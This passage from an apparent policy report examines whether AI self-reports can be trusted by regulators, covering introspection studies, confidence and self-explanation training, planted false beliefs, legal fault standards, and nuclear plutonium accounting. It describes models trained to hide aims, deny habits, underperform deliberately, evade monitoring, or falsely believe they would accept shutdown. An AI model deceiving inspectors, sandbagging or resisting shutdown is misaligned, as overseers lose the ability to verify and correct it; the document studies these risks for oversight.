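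The sceptics' best answer is a hypothetical rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow unusually large. Its reports would be accurate, depend on the internal state, and not pass through any earlier output, but the rule would observe only a single number about itself. Such a rule detects only unusual states, whereas an aim acquired in training is part of a model's normal operation. If models detect only anomalies, even a wholly honest one will report noticing nothing about the aims that most concern a regulator.

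In *LLM Introspection*, a post from 4 December, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of these experiments and repeats them on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". Other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, which Shiller thinks weakens the case for it, although definite conclusions are not yet possible. The models most likely to have the ability belong to the leading companies, and outsiders cannot run the experiment on them. Since open-weight models produce similar results for less interesting reasons, Shiller argues that researchers inside those companies should show that their models are different. A regulator with legal powers of access could also demand that evidence.

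### What happens inside the model

Behaviour alone cannot show what mechanisms produce a model's self-reports, so three studies from autumn 2026 looked for those mechanisms inside the models. Their findings support part of the case for introspection.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task they could not solve by always answering yes. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten labelled words in a prompt, or at none, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Guessing among the ten positions would succeed 10% of the time. Three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families found the right position in 54%, 44% and 66% of trials on average. When the researchers injected random patterns of the same size, accuracy fell below chance, so the models cannot have been responding only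 to the size of the disturbance.

The researchers then traced the answer to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. A group of 32 heads, 3% to 4% of the total, affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. Resetting the 32 heads to their normal values made the model answer "none" more often, even while the later heads still carried the location. This may explain how a model can contain a signal of a change but report that there was none.

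Zou and colleagues answer the anomaly objection by arguing that detecting a change in one's own activations *is* introspective access if the report depends on the change, comes from inside, and does not merely translate the change into words. That is a reasonable use of the term, but the worry about aims that are normal for a model remains. The accuracy figures also come from favourable conditions, because the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best and kept only the 300 concepts each model located most accurately. On trials with no injection, Llama correctly answered "none" only 63% of the time.

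The task may also be easier than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected patterns into one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. They used OLMo 3 32B, which has published versions from every stage of training. Early in training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, the model reached 89.6%. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the classifier scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when the researchers scrambled the labels.

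An injection therefore leaves a mark that the network's design carries forward automatically, and the model learns to detect it during training. It could do this without understanding the altered sentence. Rubin and colleagues do not think this rules out introspection, but they argue that finding the altered sentence is little evidence that a model could explain its reasoning. The result was also fragile, since injecting the pattern at a slightly later layer cut the trained model's accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%.

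The third study is closer to a regulator's concerns because it deals with a tendency the model has learned, not an inserted word. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might choose a washing machine based on his preferences about features such as noise and price. The researchers never stated these preferences, and in a separate conversation they asked the model to put numbers on them. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe anything.

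Atkinson and colleagues think the preferences had moved to earlier layers, where the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words could use them. A smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, could not describe its preferences after ordinary training, but did much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

They also compared 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in how accurately they described them. For each model, they measured which parts contributed most to its choices and which to its descriptions. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. An inspector could in principle use a comparison like this to judge whether a self-report comes from the same source as the behaviour, without trusting the report. The method requires access to the model's internals and has so far worked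 only in this narrow setting. The model could also be recalling stored facts about itself rather than observing its states as they occur, but this matters little to a regulator, since a stored fact grounded in the behaviour would be just as useful.

### When the question changes the state

Most of these experiments plant something artificial in a model or train it on an unusual task. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) studied states that arise in ordinary conversation. Martorell and Bianchi built probes, classifiers that estimate from a model's activations how happy, interested, focused or impulsive its state is. These labels describe patterns that go with happy or impulsive writing and do not imply that the model feels anything. Eight open-weight models held 100 conversations of ten turns each, and at every turn the researchers separately asked each model to rate itself from 0 to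 9.

The state the probes measured before the question explained little of the variation in the models' ratings. Even where the two were clearly related, it explained only 2%, while the state just after the question explained 13.6%. The question shifted the state a lot, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far. Over a conversation, the probe readings for happiness, interest and focus fell while the models' ratings of them rose.

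Changing the activations along a probe's direction moved the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings carry some information. But a rating was more closely related to its own state than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32. Larger models did no better, though the largest had only 27 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier system. An inspector who asks a model how impulsive it is may therefore learn something about its general condition when it answers, but little about how impulsive it was while working.

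### From an inserted word to a hidden aim

Even if the defenders are right that the best models sometimes notice an injected concept, models may not be able to learn their own abilities through introspection. A concept is a pattern that is active while the model answers. Whether a model can break into a server depends on what its weights would do with other prompts, other tools and many attempts, and the patterns active during an interview need not contain that information.

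Aims are a harder case because an aim could be active in the activations and have its own pattern. But an aim that matters only during a shutdown may be inactive when an inspector asks about it during routine questioning. A model could also notice that a concept is active without knowing what role it plays. When Lindsey injected "secrecy" into Opus 4.1, the model reported a thought about concealment. It was not keeping a secret, but an inspector who did not know about the injection could easily have taken the reply for a confession. An inspector could also make the opposite mistake, because a model that was hiding something might have no active thought about secrecy to notice.

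The models in these experiments also had nothing to gain by hiding what they noticed. A model that could observe its own hidden aim could either report that aim or leave it out. Lindsey warns that introspection could make more advanced deception possible.

The fine-tuning experiments in the previous section are more relevant to the ban. Models that researchers had trained to take risks could say that they were risk-seeking, without any practice in describing themselves. But a preference for riskier lotteries affects every choice between lotteries, and the ability to report it does not show that a model would report an aim that matters only in a rare situation such as a shutdown. A model can also learn a behaviour before it can describe it. In the study of fictional characters, the model learned to choose well long before it could say how it was choosing.

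## Can training make self-reports more accurate, or only more convincing?

In the study of fictional characters, the model learned to describe its preferences without being trained to describe them. Other researchers have trained models on self-reports directly, by showing them correct answers to questions about themselves. This works only for questions whose answers are already known, but a regulator most needs answers to questions that are still open. The value of this training therefore depends on how far the improvement carries over to questions outside it. The impossibility theorem described earlier is a reason for caution, because correct answers in training don't guarantee honest ones elsewhere.

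### Being right and being sure

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering, how accurate they would be on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. At first, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, even on questions from topics left out of the training.

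The trained confidence turned out to follow two different things. One is accuracy, the probability that the model picks the right option. The other is consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong. For a question with M options, consistency is

1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ p log p,

and p is the probability that the model gives to each option. It is 0 when the model spreads its answers evenly and 1 when it always picks the same one. Three invented questions with four options each show the difference:

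| Question | How the model answers | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| B | 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| C | 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

If a model's reported confidence reflected its accuracy, it would be almost zero on question B. If it reflected consistency instead, it would be as high on B as on A, and lower only on C.

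On questions close to the training data, the trained models' confidence tracked their accuracy. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on arithmetic, its confidence had a 0.99 correlation with its accuracy. On medical questions from new topics, its confidence fitted its consistency (0.94) better than its accuracy (0.81). It was highly confident on many questions that it reliably got wrong, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of pure guessing. When models trained on arithmetic were asked about science or medicine, their confidence tracked consistency instead.

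Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can detect how settled its answer is on any question. But it has to learn how accurate its answers are from its record on particular topics, much as an outside observer would. A model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and then it has no internal sign of the error.

The experiment tested fairly small models on simple factual questions, and it measured confidence with a trained probe, not from the models' words. If the result holds for questions about a model's own abilities, it bears directly on the ban. A model that has picked up the idea that language models cannot break into servers will answer "no" every time it is asked whether it can. Because its answers are so consistent, confidence training will probably make it report that "no" with high confidence.

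### Reporting a decision rule

Models can also learn to report how they decide. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) started from the experiment mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4o learned to weigh the features of a choice by random amounts. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it made choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. After the models were trained on the choices alone, their reports of the weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights inferred from their choices. When the researchers then showed them correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75.

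The improvement also carried over to preferences that nobody had planted. When GPT-4o chose on behalf of new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, it relied on its own assumptions about what they would want. The training raised the accuracy of its reports about these choices from 0.46 to 0.71, compared with about 0.80 for the best human result on similar tasks. Plunkett and colleagues did not test other kinds of internal process. They leave open whether the models were looking inward or, as Singh and colleagues think possible, recalling stored facts.

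A stored fact about a model's behaviour is useful to a regulator only until that behaviour changes. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' explanations keep up with such changes. The researchers trained models to say whether their answer would change if, for example, a user's hint were removed from the prompt. The correct answers used in training described each model as it was before training, but training also shifted its behaviour. When the researchers added a second training goal that kept the behaviour close to the original, the explanations tended to match the new behaviour. They did so in 79%, 82% and 63% of the cases where old and new behaviour differed on the three tasks. Without the second goal, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. A developer who trained a model only on explanations could therefore end up with one that describes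 its earlier behaviour better than its current behaviour.

### Reporting an internal state

Several groups have trained models to notice patterns that researchers inject into their activations. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained small Llama models to say which of ten sentences had an injection. The smallest, with about one billion parameters, improved from 9.6% to 60.6%, where guessing would give 10%. Larger models gained less, and the one with eight billion parameters improved from 16.8% to 28.3%. The researchers then tested whether the training carried over to a new task, saying which of two sentences had the stronger injection. The smallest model's best average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%, so this is weak evidence of a general skill.

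They also found that yes-or-no questions can be badly misleading. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, injections raised the probability of "yes" by the same amount whether the model was asked if it had detected a thought or if the Moon is made of green cheese.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) used a similar method in *Steering Awareness* and got much higher scores. Their best model detected 95.5% of injected concepts that it had not seen in training, with no false alarms. But detection fell to almost nothing when the researchers used methods that produced patterns with very different directions from those in training. The model had learned to spot only one family of changes. Training also raised one model's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even without any injection.

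In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report on states that occur in normal operation. Proprioception is the sense that tells people where their limbs are. Many language models contain groups of sub-networks called experts and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Geiping's models learned to answer questions such as which expert ranked highest at layer 17 for the word "cat". The answer is checkable, and nobody could guess it from the text. Because training keeps changing these states, Geiping read the correct answer from the model again at each step.

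The models learned most of the question types. The skill carried over to new phrasings, longer conversations and questions about the model's own earlier answers. Some questions, such as what share of the weight the leading expert received, seemed impossible to learn. When two experts were so nearly tied that rounding errors decided between them, the model named one of the two, but its choice was a guess. Honesty and truthfulness stayed about the same on other tests. Reporting accurately on its own experts is apparently a separate skill, and would not help an inspector judge whether the system would resist shutdown.

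### Explanations that persuade

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that training can make reports more convincing without making them reliable. In *Would this change your answer?*, they looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma misread a short piece of code because the labels "max" and "min" suggested a range, and renaming them almost eliminated the error.

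They trained some models on thousands of such results to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. This ability carried over well, including to kinds of prompt the training had not covered. But a stronger outside model that only read the conversation did about as well, and models trained on facts about a different model predicted that model's behaviour as accurately as it predicted its own. The question is still open, because *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models explained their own internal workings better than other models trained to explain those workings.

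Other models in the study learned to give free-form explanations of their behaviour, which is probably what a regulator would want. Karvonen and colleagues judged an explanation by whether it helped a reader, itself a language model, predict the effect of edits. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An earlier section described a related effect, in which character descriptions made models' accounts of themselves steadier but no more accurate.

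A different kind of training makes models more willing to admit what they know. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit simple factual mistakes. They then tested it on unrelated tasks, where its instructions gave it hidden aims and told it to keep them secret. It almost always admitted to these aims, whereas before the training it had always denied them. Because the aims were in its instructions, the model already had the information it needed to answer truthfully. Such training can get a model to stop lying about what it knows, but it can't help a model that is sincerely wrong.

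Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built a small add-on that makes a model describe habits it learned in training. They developed it on hundreds of models with known, planted habits, then applied it to 56 models that other researchers had trained to deny what they did. It produced at least one correct description for 50 of them. It also gave a weak signal on two models that deliberately underperformed and that ten other methods had failed to catch reliably. With the add-on, 33.0% of these models' answers mentioned underperforming, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not underperform. As in that 15.8% of answers, the add-on often makes models report habits they don't have, so a regulator would have to treat each confession as a lead to check.

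### How training can produce a false self-image

If training can teach a model true things about itself, it can also teach it false ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply a model comes to believe a false fact after training on documents that treat the fact as true. They checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it in its activations the way it represents true statements.

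For most plausible falsehoods, the answer was yes on all three counts. Models acted on the falsehoods when they wrote code or made estimates. They mostly maintained them when told that their training had included something false and asked to say what they really believed, and when another model argued against the falsehoods over several turns. Models were less consistent about falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity. A model might use the wrong law to solve a physics problem, then reject it when asked to find the error in a text.

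Models abandoned facts that appeared only in their instructions much more easily than facts learned from training on documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also found that beliefs set by a prompt hold up less well under push-back, even in models trained to accept the facts in their prompts.

These experiments concerned beliefs about the outside world, and no result here shows that the same holds for a model's beliefs about itself. It seems likely, though, because a statement such as "This model cannot find serious software flaws" is plausible and contradicts no basic knowledge. Models also seem to take much of their self-image from text about older systems, so they may have little to check it against. A developer could therefore produce a system that has a dangerous ability and sincerely denies it. Questioning would not change its answer, and an inspector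 who looked inside the model for signs of lying would find none, because the model would believe its own denial.

Training can make a model's self-reports less accurate without anyone intending it. Graders who wrongly believe that models lack an ability will reward them for denying it. A company may also adapt a model for a new purpose and change more than it meant to. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured how the responses of 213 publicly available adapted models to harmful requests differed from those of the originals. Training on harmless material, such as ordinary customer-service conversations, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the adapted model may still describe itself as it was before.

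In the same study, Yoshida and colleagues tested a partial remedy. They trained an add-on to report whether a model had become safer or riskier in areas such as violence or cybercrime, and it worked to some extent on models and areas it had not been trained on. But training it requires measurements of these shifts, which a company that never looks for side effects will not have.

### What a ban on lies alone would reward

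Suppose a regulator punishes false denials only when the model knew they were false. A model that can break into servers might admit this, lie about it, or be unaware of it. Let R be what restrictions on the model would cost its developer, F the penalty for a lie, and q the probability that outside tests reveal the ability. Assume also that investigators can always tell a lie from a mistake, which favors the rule.

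| What the model believes | What it tells the regulator | Expected cost to the developer | If R = $10 million, F = $50 million, q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can break in | It can | R | $10 million |
| It can break in | It cannot | q(R + F) | $18 million |
| It cannot break in | It cannot | qR | $3 million |

The penalty makes lying worse for developers than telling the truth, but a system's ignorance is better for them than either at any value of q above zero and below 100%. The rule thus gives developers a reason to keep a system from learning what it can do, or at least no reason to correct its ignorance. Lawyers call the human version of this wilful blindness, in which people avoid finding out what would make them guilty.

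However, developers have some commercial reason not to train models to underestimate skills that customers pay for. Slocum and colleagues' models acted on their false beliefs, so a model that wrongly believes it can't program would probably be a worse product. This would do little to deter developers from planting ignorance of skills that few customers need, such as attacking power grids.

The best reply to the incentive problem is that a model with a false self-image still has the ability, so testers can tell it to attempt the break-in, give it good tools and see what happens. A sincerely mistaken model also does not work against its testers. In the table, ignorance saves the developer (1 − q)R compared with honesty. If tests find the ability 95% of the time, that saving falls from $7 million to $500,000, which may not be worth the trouble.

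However, a model that wrongly believes a task is beyond it may still fail, because it might give up early or not try the approach that would work. Slocum and colleagues' models similarly used their false facts in practical tasks. Testers who took the failure as proof of inability would confirm the model's mistake. They could guard against this by requiring many attempts, or by training the model further on the task until its real limits show.

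Outside tests are also little help with situations that inspectors cannot stage. If training has led a model to sincerely but falsely believe that it would accept being shut down, tests may not reveal the error before the model actually faces shutdown.

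## How do law and nuclear safeguards treat honest but wrong declarations?

Governments have long dealt with false declarations made in good faith. Taxpayers misread forms, companies misjudge their products, and states lose track of nuclear material. Lawmakers decide in advance how much the speaker's state of mind matters. Nuclear inspectors measure the material themselves and report how far off their measurements might be.

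### Four fault standards

A fault standard is what someone must show about a speaker's state of mind before a false statement counts as a breach. Suppose a developer sincerely tells a regulator that its model cannot break into a certain kind of server, and tests later show that it can. Whether the developer broke the rule depends on the fault standard, and sometimes on how careful the developer was.

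| Fault standard | What the regulator must show | Sincere and careful developer | Sincere but careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The developer knew the statement was false | No breach | No breach |
| Recklessness | The developer did not believe the statement, or did not care whether it was true | No breach | No breach |
| Negligence | A reasonably careful developer would not have made the statement | No breach | Breach |
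| None | The statement was false | Breach | Breach |

The main American offence of lying to the federal government requires knowledge. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Statements or entries generally* (2011) sets out section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, which punishes anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a federal matter, usually with up to five years in prison. The offence also covers hiding a material fact by "any trick, scheme, or device", which could apply to a company that rigged its model to fail a government test.

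According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Knowingly and Willfully*, an archived guide for prosecutors, a person who makes a false statement by mistake or accident does not act knowingly. In the guide, "willfully" means little more than deliberately. Athey, Farhat and Melzer report in *DOJ Shifts Stance On False Statements Prosecutions* that the department later took the position that prosecutors must also show the speaker knew the statement was unlawful.

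In English law, deceit can be reckless as well as deliberate. The leading case began in 1883, when the directors of a tram company in Plymouth invited the public to buy shares. Their prospectus said that the company had the right to use steam power instead of horses, but it still needed the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, which consented for only some parts of the tramways. The company was wound up, and Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors.

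In *Derry v Peek*, the trial judge found that a company's directors had honestly believed its prospectus, but the Court of Appeal held them liable because they had no reasonable grounds for their belief. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision in 1889. It held that a false statement is fraudulent only if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or makes it without caring whether it is true. The directors' lawyers had argued that not caring whether a statement is true can be fraud, but making an untrue statement through carelessness is not. A lack of reasonable grounds may be evidence that the speaker did not really believe the statement, but it is not fraud in itself.

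The rule about speakers who do not believe what they say is useful for a case that earlier sections left open, in which developers have trained a model to deny an ability it has never assessed. *Derry v Peek* treats a person who makes such a claim like a liar. But the rule was made for people, who can usually tell when they don't know whether something is true, and models may not be able to tell this about their own abilities.

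The case also separates punishing a speaker from undoing the effects of a false statement. Lord Bramwell, one of the judges, pointed out that a material misrepresentation may entitle the other party to cancel a contract even if nobody committed fraud. A seller is likewise liable for breaking a warranty, whatever the seller believed. By the same logic, a regulator could withdraw an approval that rested on a false declaration without accusing anyone of lying.

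Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may fine providers of general-purpose AI models that "intentionally or negligently" supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer would have a good defence if it had tested its model thoroughly and was still wrong, but probably not if it had skipped an obvious test.

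Article 99 of the same Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, comes closest to liability without fault. It covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to requests from national authorities or notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements. For most companies, fines can reach €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. Intent and negligence are not conditions of the offence, but authorities weigh them among other factors when they decide whether to fine a company and how much.

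On its face, even a mistake made despite care breaches Article 99, but courts may interpret it less strictly. The EU's data protection law also lists intent and negligence as factors, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities may fine only intentional or negligent breaches of that law.

### Wilful blindness

The previous section showed that a ban on lies alone rewards ignorance. In people, this problem is called wilful blindness, and courts have responded with a doctrine that treats some deliberately ignorant people as if they knew.

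The US Supreme Court set out the doctrine in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), available on FindLaw. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, wanted to make deep fryers for an American firm. It bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but the cosmetic features. The fryer came from Hong Kong, so it had no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and gave a favourable opinion.

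Pentalpha argued that it had not known about the patent. The court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it meets two conditions:

1. It believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. It takes deliberate action to avoid learning that fact.

Pentalpha met both requirements. The court distinguished willful blindness from recklessness, where a person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, where a person should have known of the risk but did not.

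A developer would meet both conditions if its engineers strongly suspected that a model could attack power grids and its managers cancelled the test that would have shown it. Training the model to sincerely deny the ability, so that inspectors would hear only honest denials, might also count. The developer would then be at fault even though the model had not lied. It is also easier to get evidence of what a developer believed than of what a model believed, because companies have emails, test plans and employees who can testify.

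The effect on incentives depends on how often investigators can prove wilful blindness. In the previous section's example, a model's ignorance cost its developer only qR, or $3 million, where R is the cost of restrictions ($10 million) and q is the chance that outside tests reveal the ability (30%). The penalty for a lie, F, was $50 million. Now let r be the probability that, once tests reveal the ability, investigators can also prove that the developer avoided the facts. The expected cost of ignorance becomes

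q(R + rF),

which is $3 million + r × $15 million. Honesty costs $10 million, so ignorance stops paying once r exceeds 7/15, or about 47%. If tests revealed the ability 95% of the time, the threshold would be about 1%. Good testing therefore makes the doctrine much more effective, even if investigators can rarely prove what a company suspected.

The doctrine does not cover a developer that never suspected anything. It may not cover one that suspected an ability but never tested for it, because the Supreme Court required deliberate action. The Justice Department's guide is somewhat broader, since it sometimes allows reckless disregard for the truth to count as knowledge under section 1001. Neither would cover false self-images that arise by accident.

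### What the new AI laws punish

California and New York have both passed laws about false statements on catastrophic AI risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers of the largest models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Penalties reach $1 million per violation and apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

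The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* has the same ban and exception, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It amends the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California reached this wording by relaxing its rule and New York by tightening its own, and both ended up close to a negligence standard. An analysis by the California Assembly lists the exception for reasonable good-faith statements among the amendments that softened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's governor signed a first version of its law in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The National Law Review described the first version as banning only false statements that developers made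 "knowingly".

California and New York excuse a developer's wrong statement only if it was both honest and reasonable. This standard is stricter than the one in *Derry v Peek*, where the tram directors escaped liability because their belief was honest, even though the Court of Appeal thought it unreasonable. A developer in their position could not use the California or New York exception.

Suppose a developer publishes a statement that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, and its only evidence is the model's self-report. The developer may be sincere, but the research in earlier sections would make the statement hard to defend as reasonable under the exception. As researchers learn more about how inaccurate self-reports are, developers can rely on them less, even if the law never changes.

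New York uses a stricter rule for simpler facts. Large developers must file a disclosure statement listing details such as their business names, addresses and main owners. If the statement contains false information, the state can charge $1,000 for each day the developer fails to correct it, and the law has no exception for good faith. This is reasonable because a company can look up its own address but can only estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Because the penalty grows daily, a developer that quickly corrects an honest mistake pays little.

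All these laws cover statements by a company or a person, not by an AI system. A model's false answer matters only if the company adopts it, for instance by including it in a report. None of the clauses makes clear whether an answer that a model gives directly to an inspector counts as a statement by its developer. The European Commission may be able to avoid the question, because it can also fine a provider that refuses to give it access to a model for evaluation.

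The two states' closest equivalent to the Beijing clause is in their incident-reporting rules. Developers must report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. The laws punish the developer's failure to report, not the deception itself. A model that sincerely gave its developer a wrong answer would probably not trigger the duty, since it would not be using deceptive techniques.

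### Counting plutonium

Nuclear safeguards treat wrong declarations differently. Non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nobody has diverted it to weapons. Japan, for instance, accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in the country (Japan Atomic Energy Commission, 2026).

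The template for these agreements is an IAEA document from the early 1970s known as INFCIRC/153. In outline, checking a plant works like this:

1. The operator keeps records of the material it started with, received and sent out. The state reports these to the IAEA.
2. At the end of a period, the operator measures what is actually there. Inspectors check the records and take their own measurements.
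3. The difference between the records and the measured stock is the material unaccounted for, or MUF.
4. Under paragraph 30, the agency states the MUF for each accounting area and period, along with the limits of accuracy of the figures.

As a formula,

MUF = (B + X − Y) − E,

where B is the measured stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and E is the measured stock at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg, it should have 120 kg left. If measurements find only 115 kg, the MUF is 5 kg.

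A MUF of 5 kg does not show that anyone stole plutonium, because some of it may be stuck in pipes and every measurement contains some error. Whether it is alarming depends on the limits of accuracy. Let σ be the typical error in the MUF. If inspectors raise an alarm whenever the MUF exceeds 1.64σ, they will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing is missing. Their chance of detecting a real loss of L kilograms is

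Φ(L/σ − 1.64),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed measurement falls less than z standard deviations above its average. The IAEA's benchmark for L is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which nobody can rule out that a state could make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg. If σ is 3 kg, inspectors have about an 85% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg. If σ is 30 kg, as it might be at a much larger plant, they have about an 8% chance. An honest declaration of such a plant's stock could easily hide a bomb's worth of plutonium in its margin of error.

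### The missing plutonium at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that a plant at Tokai that extracts plutonium from spent nuclear fuel had, since opening in 1977, produced 206 kg less plutonium than it should have. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported that the science ministry had informed the IAEA and denied that anyone had illicitly removed plutonium. The newspaper Dawn put the plant's total output at 6,890 kg and described the shortfall as enough for 25 nuclear bombs. An official attributed the shortfall mostly to poor measurement and miscalculation.

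Two months later the ministry cut the figure. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported a new shortfall of 59 kg and attributed most of the original one to a computational error. The significant quantity gives a sense of scale:

| Shortfall | Plutonium | Significant quantities of 8 kg | Share of plutonium extracted since 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First announced | 206 kg | about 26 | 3.0% |
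| Revised | 59 kg | about 7 | 0.9% |

The revised shortfall was an error of less than 1%, but it was still more than seven times the amount that counts as significant. Averaged over about 25 years, the original shortfall was roughly 8 kg a year and the revised one between 2 and 3 kg.

The IAEA treated the case as a measurement problem. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003), the agency acknowledged that the material sent to waste storage had not been adequately measured. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, remained confident that nobody had diverted any. The agency also relied on its own checks. It had inspected the plant since 1977, and in 1996 it had agreed with Japan on random sampling of the highly radioactive liquid waste in the storage tanks. UN News reported that the agency expected Japan's corrected figures to match its independent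 data.

Tokai had also had trouble finding plutonium that was still in the plant. In 1994 officials admitted that 154 pounds (about 70 kg) had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle radioactive material, on a fuel production line. A spokesman for the operator said nobody had expected so much to remain stuck, according to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), an article from the anti-nuclear group WISE.

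Some doubt remained after the figures were corrected. Japan's 2004 data attributed a 4 kg decrease in plutonium at the Tokai reprocessing plant to internal processes such as transfers to waste. CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, objected in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* that some of this plutonium was clearly unaccounted for, but that the published figures did not show how much.

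Two features of nuclear safeguards are useful for thinking about AI. First, declarations are expected to contain errors, and the size of those errors must be estimated before anyone asks about motives. Second, the IAEA can act without proving that a state lied. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, its governing board can act if it finds that the agency is unable to verify that no diversion has taken place. A state that measures its stocks badly can therefore face consequences even if it is sincere.

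A state could still hide a small diversion within the margin that inspectors allow for honest error. The IAEA therefore also uses other methods, such as seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved the material. Even so, the Tokai plant operated for nearly two decades before the 1996 agreement on sampling its waste tanks.

### What cannot be weighed

The comparison with AI works best for capabilities. A regulator could ask a developer to declare what its model can do, test the model, and report the difference along with the uncertainty in the tests. But while measurements of plutonium can be too high or too low, capability tests tend to underestimate. A model that breaks into a server during a test has proved that it can, but a model that fails may still be able to.

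Accountants can also balance a plant's books because plutonium does not appear from nowhere, and whatever leaves one tank must be in another tank, in the waste or outside the plant, apart from small losses through radioactive decay that they can calculate. A model's abilities follow no such rule. Further training can add a new one, and different software around the same model can change how often it succeeds, so a correct declaration can become false without anything visibly entering or leaving.

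Dispositions are even less like material an inspector can weigh. Measuring plutonium does not change it, but a model may behave differently when questioned or tested. There is also no agreed equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium when it comes to a tendency to resist shutdown. A regulator could set one, such as resistance in fewer than one in a thousand shutdowns, and the roughly 3,000 trials called for in an earlier section would then provide something like a limit of accuracy. But the result would apply only to shutdowns like those in the trials, and nobody can calculate how much a staged shutdown differs from a real one.

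## What can a regulator learn from an honest but unreliable report?

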